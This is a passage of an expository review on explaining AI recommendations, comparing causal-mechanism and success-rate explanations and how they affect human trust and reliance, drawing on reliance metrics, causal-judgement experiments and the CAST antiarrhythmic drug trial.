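# Explaining AI recommendations by causal mechanism and by success rate: effects on trust and reliance

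## What an explanation of a recommendation can say, and how reliance on it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise people in medicine, lending and many other fields. A decision-support system takes information about a case, such as a patient's symptoms, and recommends an action, which a person then follows or rejects. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, developers often attach an explanation, hoping the person will follow good advice and reject bad advice. The field that designs these explanations is called explainable AI.

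An explanation of a recommended action can include a causal chain, or mechanism, which lists the steps by which the action should produce its result. It can also include a success rate, the share of past cases in which the desired result followed the action. Psychologists who study causal reasoning make a similar distinction. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) contrasts knowledge of how a cause works with knowledge of how regularly cause and effect occur together.

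### One recommendation in four versions

Suppose that a system advises a doctor about a patient whose sinus infection has lasted eleven days, and that it recommends an invented antibiotic, drug A. The doctor might see any of these messages:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Bare | Prescribe drug A for seven days. |
| With a causal chain | Prescribe drug A for seven days. It stops the bacteria from building their cell walls, so that they burst as they grow. As their number falls, the swelling goes down and the sinuses drain. |
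| With a success rate | Prescribe drug A for seven days. Of 100 similar patients who took it, 80 recovered within two weeks. |
| Combined explanation | Prescribe drug A for seven days. It stops the bacteria from building their cell walls, so that they burst as they grow. As their number falls, the swelling goes down and the sinuses drain. Of 100 similar patients who took it, 80 recovered within two weeks. |

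A doctor can check the causal chain against the patient. If the infection is viral, there are no bacterial walls to attack, so the first step cannot happen. But the chain doesn't show how often the drug works, and a drug with a sound mechanism may still fail in most patients, for instance because too little of it reaches the sinuses. The success rate would reveal such a failure, but it doesn't explain why this patient might differ from the other hundred. In principle, each makes up for a gap in the other, though whether people use them that way has to be tested by experiment.

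### Explaining the action and explaining the model

Both ingredients describe the action and its effects in the world, not how the model arrived at its output. A machine-learning model might recommend drug A because patients with long-lasting symptoms did well on it in the training records, without representing bacteria or cell walls at all. The causal chain in the message would then be true of the drug but play no part in the model's computation. A faithful account of that computation might include nothing about why the drug works.

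Most of the explanations that researchers test describe the model. A feature attribution lists how much each input contributed to the output (SHAP and LIME are common methods). It might show that the patient's eleven days of symptoms raised the score for drug A and the absence of fever lowered it. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that after only five days of symptoms the system would have advised waiting. A hasty reader could mistake this for a claim about the disease. A global explanation states the model's general rule, such as "drug A whenever symptoms exceed ten days". None of these three types gives a causal mechanism or a success rate. An explanation by similar examples shows past cases that resemble the present one. If the cases record both treatment and outcome, they give a rough success rate from a handful of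 patients whom the system picked.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) tabulates earlier experiments on such explanations. Five tested feature attributions for individual cases. Two of these found that the attributions helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, two found that they did harm, and one found no effect. The table has no entry for causal chains.

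Percentages are also easy to confuse, because three different quantities can appear beside a recommendation in the same form. The success rate is how often the recommended action works. System accuracy is how often the AI's outputs are correct overall. Case confidence is the AI's stated probability that its output is correct in the present case. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed dermatologists photographs of skin lesions with a simulated AI's classifications. The participants learned at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, which is system accuracy, and then saw a separate figure for each lesion, such as "83% malignant", which works as case confidence. They saw no success rate because the AI classified lesions but did not recommend treatment.

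These quantities vary independently. For a disease that resists every available drug, a system might pick the best drug 95 times in 100, yet only 20 patients in 100 might recover. A doctor who reads an unlabeled "80%" beside drug A cannot know whether the number describes the drug, the system or the patient.

### What a success rate leaves out

Eighty recoveries in 100 look like strong evidence for drug A, but many infections clear up by themselves. To judge the drug, the doctor also needs the comparison rate: the share of similar cases in which the desired result occurred without the action. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar patients recovered without drug A. The simplest measure of whether the action changes the outcome is the difference in rates, which psychologists write as ΔP:

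ΔP = success rate − comparison rate = 80/100 − 60/100 = 0.20

If the two groups of patients are otherwise alike, drug A adds about 20 recoveries per 100 patients, and the other 60 would have happened anyway. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, calculate the same measure, ΔP, from four counts: patients who took the treatment and recovered (a), took it and did not recover (b), went without it and recovered (c), and went without it and did not recover (d). The formula is ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d). In their example, 80% of patients recover with a pill and 80% without it, so ΔP is zero and the figures give no reason to think the pill helps. A negative value suggests that the treatment prevents recovery. A success rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any ΔP from 0.80, if nobody recovers untreated, to −0.20, if everybody does. People who don't know the comparison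 rate, or overlook it, often believe that treatments work when they do nothing.

ΔP can itself mislead when hidden factors are at work, so *Biased Sampling and Causal Estimation of Health-Related Information* makes their absence a condition for using it. If doctors had given drug A mainly to patients with mild infections, its success rate would be high for reasons unrelated to the drug. Randomised trials deal with this by assigning the treatment by chance, so that the untreated group is a fair comparison.

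None of the four messages about drug A includes the figure of 60. Even a doctor who reads a combined explanation, defined here as a causal chain plus a success rate, cannot compute ΔP. The causal chain gives some reason to believe that the drug has an effect, but does not indicate how large the effect is.

### Trust, reliance and the ways of measuring them

Researchers on automation commonly treat trust as an attitude, following John Lee and Katrina See, who defined it in 2004 as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. They usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether a person follows the advice, adjusts towards it or rejects it. Schemmer and colleagues point out that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general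 and turn down one particular suggestion.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on the AI also tended to follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was moderate (0.425), so questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

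Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten measured it from people's final decisions alone. By that measure, a doctor who was already right and then received right advice counts as relying appropriately, although the advice may have had no influence. Another ten used measures that also account for the first decision, which require people to decide alone, see the advice and then decide again.

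Where the answer is a number, researchers can compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 40%, the system puts it at 80%, and the doctor moves to 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 1 means the doctor adopted it completely, and a negative weight means the doctor moved away from it. For choices between fixed options, a simpler measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the system was right, though a weight of 0.25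 is too low if it was right and too high if it was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair of measures that do refer to the truth. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was initially wrong and the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = decisions corrected after right advice / initially wrong decisions that met right advice

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was initially right and the advice was wrong:

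relative self-reliance = decisions kept against wrong advice / initially right decisions that met wrong advice

As a small example, take a doctor who decides in 20 cases whether to treat or to wait, once alone and once with advice.

| Doctor's first decision | Advice | Cases | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Corrects 2, leaves 3 wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Keeps 3, switches 1 to the wrong answer |
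| Right | Right | 10 | Keeps all 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps it |

Relative AI reliance is 2/5, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 3/4, or 75%. Both measures exclude the eleven cases of initial agreement, because they don't show whether the doctor relied on the system or on personal judgement. The doctor ends with 15 right decisions, one more than before the advice. A colleague who made the same first decisions and then adopted every recommendation would also end with 15, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two doctors, although the colleague's relative AI reliance would be 100% and relative self-reliance would be zero.

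Schemmer and colleagues' test of these measures shows why a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for them. In their experiment, 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%). Rated trust was practically the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Highlighting may therefore have changed participants' reliance without changing their trust. Highlighted words give neither a causal chain nor a success rate, so the result is relevant to the choice of measure but provides little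 evidence about explanations that combine the two.

Explanations can also raise one share while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions alone, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for the first difference runs from 0.3 to 32.9%), but the pattern is consistent with examples making the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

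A single score for appropriate reliance can hide such a pattern, because when most of the advice is right, following advice more often raises the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised its overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

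### Dermatologists who trusted the AI more

Küper and colleagues found the same trade-off among professionals. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the German professional association, with an average of about 15 years' experience. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong on five images, and it gave no reasons for its positions.

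The dermatologists mostly kept their initial judgements. They corrected 139 of the 1,384 initially wrong judgements after receiving right advice, a relative AI reliance of 10.0%, and kept 487 of the 569 initially right judgements after receiving wrong advice, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to roughly 65%. The scoring may explain part of the low correction rate. It counted every answer in the middle of the scale, from 41 to 60, as wrong, so a doctor who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after right advice was still scored as wrong.

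A questionnaire then measured trust in the system. Dermatologists who reported more trust had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they accepted more good corrections but also gave up more correct judgements of their own. The associations were weak. Küper and colleagues report that trust explains 24.1% and 21% of the variation, but the accompanying test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, and the reported figures appear to be unsquared correlation coefficients. The researchers did not manipulate trust, so people may have come to trust the AI because they had followed it.

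If these doctors had adopted every recommendation, they would have been right on 19 of 24 images (79%), well above what they achieved, so the results don't show that they trusted the AI too much. More trust would probably have raised their accuracy, but by making them accept more advice overall, including more wrong advice. Whether that improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right where the doctor is wrong. Better reliance in the stricter sense requires both shares to rise, or one to rise without the other falling.

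### The objection to scoring after the fact

All these measures of appropriate reliance judge a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this confuses good decisions with lucky ones. Suppose that when a doctor and the system disagree in a certain kind of case, the system is right nine times in ten, and the doctor can't tell which case it will get wrong. A doctor who follows the system every time is choosing well. The measures would still count the tenth case as over-reliance, and would reward a colleague who rejected the advice out of stubbornness.

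With treatments, even the outcome may not show whether the advice was right. A patient who takes drug A and recovers could be one of the 60 in 100 who would have recovered without it. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly used these measures on classification tasks with a known answer. Recommendations to act seldom have a known answer.

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment. The appropriate level is that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. They divide a person's shortfall from that ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

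The doctor with the 20 cases can serve again. If the available information sufficed to settle every disagreement, an ideal decision-maker would follow the system in five of the nine disagreements and get 19 cases right. The doctor followed it in only three. Three well-chosen switches would have given 17 right decisions, so two of the four missing decisions are reliance loss. The doctor actually got 15, because one of the three switches was a mistake, and the other two missing decisions are discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the most that human and AI together could gain over the better of the two alone. Here that is four decisions, and each loss is one half.)

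The division changes how earlier experiments can be interpreted. In a study of law-school admission questions by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations brought no measurable improvement, which the original analysis attributed to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often but lost little by it; most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an earlier hotel-review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, with about the same reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that an accuracy figure carries information about how the AI's outputs relate to the truth, whereas LIME and SHAP describe only the AI's decision rule. This suggestion is tentative, because one overall figure cannot by itself identify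 the cases in which the AI is wrong; people would have to combine it with their own sense of how hard each review was. The figure was also the accuracy of the system, so the result does not show what effect the success rate of a recommended action would have.

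## Lay judges given a mechanism, a table of frequencies, or both

The psychologists Nadya Vasilyeva and Tania Lombrozo asked American crowdworkers to judge claims about a possible cause and its effect, and independently varied the mechanism and the frequencies presented with each claim. They reported their first experiments in a conference paper, *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, then reanalysed the data and added another experiment in a 2022 journal article with the same title. The experiments did not involve an AI system or recommendations.

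### The cyclist item

One item in the conference paper described a survey of 160 cyclists that recorded each cyclist's gender and whether a bus had ever hit them at an intersection. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo chose unlikely pairs of variables like these so that participants would have few prior beliefs about them. A table showed how many women and how many men a bus had hit, and how many of each it had not. ΔP, here the share of women hit minus the share of men hit, was 0.04, 0.33, 0.64 or 1. At 0.04 the two shares were almost equal, and at 1 a bus had hit every woman and no man.

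Such a table corresponds to a success rate and a comparison rate together, whereas a combined explanation includes only the first.

Participants also read one of three statements about the link:

| Condition | Content of the statement |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | The researchers who designed the survey had no particular hypothesis about the two facts. |
| Bare assertion | The researchers expected a multi-step pathway: women and men behave differently on the road, and this changes their chances of a collision with a bus. |
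| Full steps | The researchers expected that women, who face more pressure to obey rules, stop at red lights more often. This puts them in bus drivers' blind spot, so buses hit them more often. |

Each participant in the early experiments gave one kind of judgement, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated causal strength, meaning how strong a causal relationship they thought there was between being a woman and getting hit. Others rated how good "Because they are women" was as an explanation of why some cyclists get hit by buses. The rest rated how well they felt they understood the relationship. These judgements can differ. For example, trial figures might convince a doctor that drug A works, yet "because she took drug A" could still seem a poor explanation of a patient's recovery.

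The researchers excluded 217 people from Experiment 1a, leaving 492, and 198 from Experiment 1b, leaving about 480. Most of those excluded had failed a memory test at the end, which a participant could fail with one mistake in matching causes to effects. The results therefore describe people who read and remembered the material, and users of a decision-support system may not read so carefully.

### How the two ingredients add up

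Experiment 1a compared giving the full steps of the mechanism with giving no mechanism. The table affected ratings of the explanation much more than the mechanism did. Mean ratings rose from 3.01 to 4.79, 5.56 and 6.43 as ΔP increased, while the full steps raised them from 4.61 to 5.29. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo report a partial eta squared (the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after removing the effects of the other factors) of 0.428 for the table and 0.046 for the mechanism.

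The design favoured the table, however. The session began with training in how to read frequency tables, and each participant saw all four levels of ΔP but only one mechanism condition. Experiment 2 removed most of this advantage. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo shortened the training and showed each of 251 participants (after excluding 81 others) all three mechanism conditions, combined with a ΔP either near zero or equal to 1. Ratings of the explanation rose from 2.76 to 5.74 with the higher ΔP, an effect size of 0.478. They also rose from 3.69 with no mechanism to 4.34 with the bare assertion and 4.72 with the full steps, an effect size of 0.156. The table still had the larger effect, but the experiment compared almost no relationship with a perfect one, and few real treatments have a ΔP near 1.

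The two effects did not interact (p = 0.71), so the benefit of a mechanism did not measurably depend on the figures beside it. If the ingredients simply add, the reported averages imply these ratings of the explanation:

| | ΔP near 0 | ΔP = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Full steps | 3.2 | 6.2 |

The left-hand column is troubling because a story about blind spots raises the rating by about a point even when women and men have almost the same collision record, which leaves hardly any difference for a mechanism to explain. A careful judge would usually give the mechanism more weight when the frequencies show a relationship, since it then helps to rule out coincidence or a hidden common cause. In the same way, a plausible causal chain could make a recommendation for an ineffective drug look better even to people who can see the relevant figures.

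In Experiment 1a, by contrast, the full steps raised ratings of the explanation by 1.29 points at the lowest ΔP and by only 0.13 at the highest, as if people used the mechanism to make up for weak figures. In the 2022 reanalysis, the pattern for causal strength was the opposite, and people responded more strongly to the table when they had a mechanism. Neither pattern recurred in the later experiments, and Vasilyeva and Lombrozo put little weight on them.

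Additivity is not well established either. Only 86 people rated explanations in Experiment 2, and a sample that small could miss a moderate interaction. Earlier research also suggests that mechanism and frequency interact. Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, describe experiments by Jonathan Fugelsang and Valerie Thompson in which frequencies changed people's beliefs more when a plausible mechanism linked cause and effect, as with severed brake lines and a car accident, than when none did, as with a flat tyre and a car that fails to start. The two results may be compatible, because people already know that a flat tyre does not stop an engine from starting, whereas participants in the cyclist experiment merely lacked a mechanism. An explanation that conflicts with what a doctor knows could therefore weaken the effect of a success rate, even if leaving out the mechanism would not.

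### Whether the steps matter

The evidence is mixed on whether developers can simply state that a mechanism exists instead of spelling out its steps. In Experiment 1b, the bare assertion raised ratings of the explanation from 4.33 to 4.73, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.10). In Experiment 2, it produced a reliable increase. The conference paper reported a further gain from the full steps in Experiment 2, but in the reanalysis that gain was no longer reliable for ratings of the explanation (p = 0.13).

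The results were clearer in Experiment 3, where Vasilyeva and Lombrozo removed the tables and put the mechanism in the sentence that participants rated. After 16 exclusions, 91 people each rated both causal strength and quality of explanation. Averaged over both judgements, ratings were 1.71 with no mechanism, 2.20 with the bare assertion and 3.43 with the full steps. For quality of explanation alone, the steps added 1.57 points over the assertion. Participants were partly rating the steps themselves, as people also do when an AI system includes a causal chain in its message. Even with the full steps, the average was well below the middle of the nine-point scale, so most of these odd claims remained unconvincing without figures.

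The early experiments also had a confound. Participants who read a mechanism learned that the researchers had expected a relationship, while the others learned that the researchers had no hypothesis. The experts' expectation could therefore have produced some of the mechanism's apparent effect. In Experiment 4, which was new in the journal article, all participants learned that two of the three researchers expected a positive correlation. Among the 405 participants (124 more failed the memory test), the full steps still raised ratings of the explanation from 4.86 to 5.56. A mechanism thus has some effect beyond the impression that an expert believes the claim. This matters for AI because any recommendation already implies an expectation that the action will work.

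### The question determines which ingredient looks better

The mechanism and the frequency table affected the three judgements to different degrees. In Experiment 2, raising ΔP from near zero to 1 added 4.87 points to causal strength, 2.97 to quality of explanation and 2.12 to the sense of understanding. Giving the full steps of the mechanism added 1.04 points to quality of explanation, 0.91 to understanding and only 0.44 to causal strength. In Experiment 4, the mechanism again had a larger effect on quality of explanation than on causal strength, but the difference between the tables' effects on these two ratings was only marginally significant.

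A developer who asks users "Was this a good explanation?" will therefore tend to favour causal chains. Frequencies will make more difference if the question is whether the recommended action works. Whether to prescribe drug A depends mainly on whether it works, so a survey of satisfaction with explanations could lead the developer to choose the less useful type of information.

Mechanisms do help people extend a finding to new cases, which frequencies alone do not. The journal article illustrates this with the Vienna General Hospital in the nineteenth century, where about 10% of mothers died of childbed fever in one clinic and under 4% in another. People could tell from the difference that something was wrong in the first clinic, but not what would happen if midwives took over the deliveries there. Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors were carrying material from autopsies to the delivery room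 on their hands. Once people knew this, they could predict that midwives would have better results and that handwashing would help.

Experiment 4 tested the same idea with an invented link between raising twins and detecting an approaching tsunami early. The proposed mechanism was that parents of twins get daily practice in noticing small differences. Participants later judged which of two people was more likely to detect a tsunami. In the narrow version, one was raising twins. In the broad version, one was an expert on forged artworks, who would have practised the same skill in another way. Strong covariation moved the narrow judgements by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale and left the broad ones unchanged. The mechanism moved the narrow judgements by 0.30 points and the broad ones by 0.88.

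If a patient is allergic to drug A, its success rate does not help the doctor choose a substitute. The causal chain gives the doctor a reason to look for another drug that attacks bacterial cell walls, or perhaps to avoid chemically related ones. But participants generalised from the mechanism about twins even though it was a hypothesis the researchers had made up. The experiment shows that people use mechanisms to reach conclusions about new cases, but it did not test whether they can tell a sound mechanism from a false one.

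### Evidence about people in general and about one patient

When people look for the cause of a single event, they often start with mechanisms. Johnson and Ahn describe influential experiments from 1995 in which Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues asked participants what they would want to know to explain events such as "John had an accident on Route 7 yesterday". Participants usually asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether John was drunk or the car had a fault. They seldom asked whether other people had also had accidents that night, which would have shown how accidents were distributed.

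A mechanism might persuade people simply because it implies frequencies. Anyone who reads that John cannot drive will infer that he has more accidents than other people. To separate the two, Ahn and colleagues had one group rate how strong a covariation such a statement implied. A new group read either the statement or a description of the equivalent covariation, such as that John is much more likely than others to have an accident. They blamed the stated cause much more often when they read the mechanism than when they read the covariation. The mechanism in this item, though, is a single fact about John rather than a chain of steps like the one for drug A.

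In *Statistical and Mechanistic Information in Evaluating Causal Claims* (2017), Samuel Johnson and Frank Keil found that people's preference between statistical and mechanistic evidence depends on whether a claim concerns people in general or one person. They asked crowdworkers which type of evidence would best help them decide whether a claim was true. One claim was that eating polar bear liver makes people dizzy, and the individual version was that it had made Bill dizzy. The options were measurements of dizziness in many people who had or had not eaten the liver, an explanation of why the liver would cause dizziness, and a single other case. Each experiment had 80 participants and excluded five. The second experiment told participants that both the cause and the effect had occurred, so the only doubt was whether one had caused the other.

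| Claim | Statistics | Mechanism | Another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people in general | 55.3% | 36.8% | 7.9% |
| Experiment 1, one person | 41.6% | 47.5% | 11.0% |
| Experiment 2, people in general | 62.0% | 30.4% | 7.6% |
| Experiment 2, one person | 47.6% | 41.4% | 11.0% |

In both experiments, the share of people choosing statistics fell by about 14 percentage points when the claim was about one person. Two follow-up studies, one with open questions and one with separate ratings for each type of evidence, found a reliable difference only for statistics. People seem to value statistics less when a claim is about an individual, but they don't necessarily value mechanisms more.

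Johnson and Keil argue that this shift is hard to justify. Suppose a smoker called Jack sues a tobacco company, and the jurors know only that he smoked and developed lung cancer. They have to judge his claim from the general link between smoking and cancer, as they would in a lawsuit on behalf of all smokers. So they should weigh an epidemiologist's figures against a biologist's account of the mechanism in the same way in both trials.

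A treatment recommendation has the same structure, because it concerns one patient but rests on evidence from many. If nothing distinguishes the patient with the sinus infection from the 100 earlier patients, then 80% is the best available estimate of her chance of recovery with drug A. A doctor who gives the figure less weight because "this patient is an individual" only loses information. But if the doctor knows something that affects a step in the causal chain, such as a test result showing that the infection is viral, the earlier patients are no longer similar in the respect that matters, and the doctor is right to let the mechanism override the figure. Johnson and Keil studied claims about what had caused an event, whereas a recommendation predicts what an action will cause, so the same shift may not occur with recommendations. If it does, a success rate will be least persuasive where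 decision-support systems present it, beside the name of a particular patient.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell once participants had tried to explain the items. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as national capitals, or of procedures such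 as cooking pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one proposed source of the illusion, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. A doctor who has prescribed an antibiotic hundreds of times may likewise mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that even explaining an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion. The usual account, that ratings of understanding fall because trying to explain something exposes particular gaps, therefore cannot be complete.

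The illusion was one reason why Vasilyeva and Lombrozo tested the bare assertion that a pathway exists. If people are content with a sketchy grasp of mechanisms, that assertion might satisfy them, and in Experiment 2 it partly did. In Experiment 1a, participants who saw a ΔP near zero rated causal strength at 2.43 but their understanding of the relationship at 4.68. Some may reasonably have meant that they understood there was no relationship. In Experiment 4, the researchers instead asked whether knowing the cause helps to understand the effect, and the answers followed the frequencies about as closely as ratings of causal strength did. A feeling of understanding therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well the evidence supports a claim.

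A causal chain from an AI system could strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this may happen when a trusted source gives a shallow explanation that seems deep. The message about drug A could have this effect because it reads smoothly but leaves out whether enough of the drug reaches the sinuses. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes related research in which people's rated understanding of an AI consistently fell once they had to apply it. Those explanations concerned how the model worked, not the effects of an action, but the same remedy may still apply. Asking a doctor to say how drug A would work in this patient should reveal more than asking whether the explanation was clear.

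### From ratings to decisions

Participants in these experiments did not have to act on a claim or receive advice that was right or wrong, so their ratings cannot be used to calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. The closest equivalent to bad advice is the claim with a ΔP near zero, and participants rated the explanation for that claim higher when it included a mechanism.

That does not show how decisions would change, because people may need to rate an explanation above some threshold before they follow the recommendation. If the threshold were 6, adding a causal chain would change decisions only for the effective action, whose implied rating in Experiment 2 rises from 5.2 to 6.2. If it were 3, the chain would change decisions only for the useless action, whose implied rating rises from 2.2 to 3.2. The same one-point gain could therefore improve reliance or damage it,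 depending on the threshold. Testing this requires an experiment in which people can accept or reject recommendations, some of them wrong. An experiment on telehealth screening for strep throat comes closer to this by placing accuracy figures beside an AI's explanations.

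## Heart-rhythm drugs and the medical dispute over mechanism and trial results

Participants in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* rated an explanation more highly when it included a mechanism, even when the frequencies showed almost no relationship to explain. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much evidence a mechanism provides. Doctors and philosophers of medicine have argued about this for decades, often citing a case from cardiology in which drugs with a convincing mechanism turned out to kill patients.

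### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart, and these survivors run a higher risk of sudden death. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide can suppress the extra beats. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, set out the reasoning that supported the drugs. The patient swallows the drug, and the blood carries it to the heart, where it changes the electrical behaviour of the heart's cells and makes extra beats rarer. With fewer extra beats, the patient should be less likely to die suddenly.

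The last step was weak because extra beats might cause sudden death or might only be a sign of a damaged heart. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, reduced deaths, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description of the trial's aims, notes that nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm) or in some other way. A pilot study was too small to settle the matter. It divided 502 patients among five groups, according to a record at Washington University in St. Louis, and at the later trial's death rates, a group of 100 would have had between three and eight deaths.

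The full trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a planned enrolment of 4,400, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. It admitted patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first gave each patient active drugs and recorded the heartbeat. Encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned only those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. Every step in the causal chain except the last had therefore already occurred in these patients.

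The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the slightly larger final totals.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause, preliminary report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, preliminary report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
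| Deaths from any cause, final analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The final figures imply about one additional death for every 21 patients who took encainide or flecainide. The investigators continued testing moricizine and, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia. They stopped the moricizine trial early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug. In the longer phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) counts 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since a third drug that suppressed extra beats also failed to save lives, the earlier result is less likely to be due to something peculiar to encainide and flecainide.

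Suppose a decision-support system had recommended flecainide in 1988 with a combined explanation, giving the causal chain above and adding that such drugs suppressed extra beats in 75 of 100 patients. The figure would have been accurate, but it measures a surrogate endpoint, an intermediate result that stands in for the one the patient cares about. Even a survival rate would not have revealed the danger without a placebo comparison. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on active drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% of those on placebo, a difference in rates (ΔP) of 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05.

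### Why evidence-based medicine puts trials first

Evidence-based medicine is a movement that asks doctors to base treatment on the best available research. In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) quote an early statement of its position, according to which intuition, unsystematic experience and "pathophysiologic rationale" (reasoning from how a disease and its treatment work in the body) are not sufficient grounds for a clinical decision. The movement's hierarchies of evidence rank systematic reviews and randomised trials near the top and mechanistic studies near the bottom.

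The heart-rhythm trial shows the reason for this ranking. Comparing deaths in two randomised groups measures the net result of everything the drug does, including effects that nobody suspects, whereas a causal chain includes only the effects its author thought of. In the trial's final analysis, 17 patients on encainide or flecainide and 5 on placebo died of heart problems other than arrhythmia, mostly shock after another heart attack or chronic heart failure. Reasoning about extra heartbeats did not predict those deaths, and the investigators still could not say how the drugs had caused them.

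Jones and colleagues also quote the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who observes that accounts of mechanisms are usually incomplete but read like complete stories. Experts are therefore susceptible to something like the illusion of explanatory depth. Jeremy Howick's examples of plausible reasoning that did harm include bloodletting and the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs.

### The argument for requiring both

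The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that neither kind of evidence normally establishes a cause without the other. Their proposal, the Russo-Williamson thesis, has grown into a theory called evidential pluralism. In the version that Jones and colleagues defend, someone who wants to establish that A causes B must establish two things:

- A and B are correlated after allowing for other factors that could affect both.
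- Mechanisms link A to B and can account for the size of the correlation.

Chance, bias or a hidden common cause may explain a correlation that has no mechanism behind it. If a mechanism exists but there is no correlation, other mechanisms may be cancelling its effect on the outcome.

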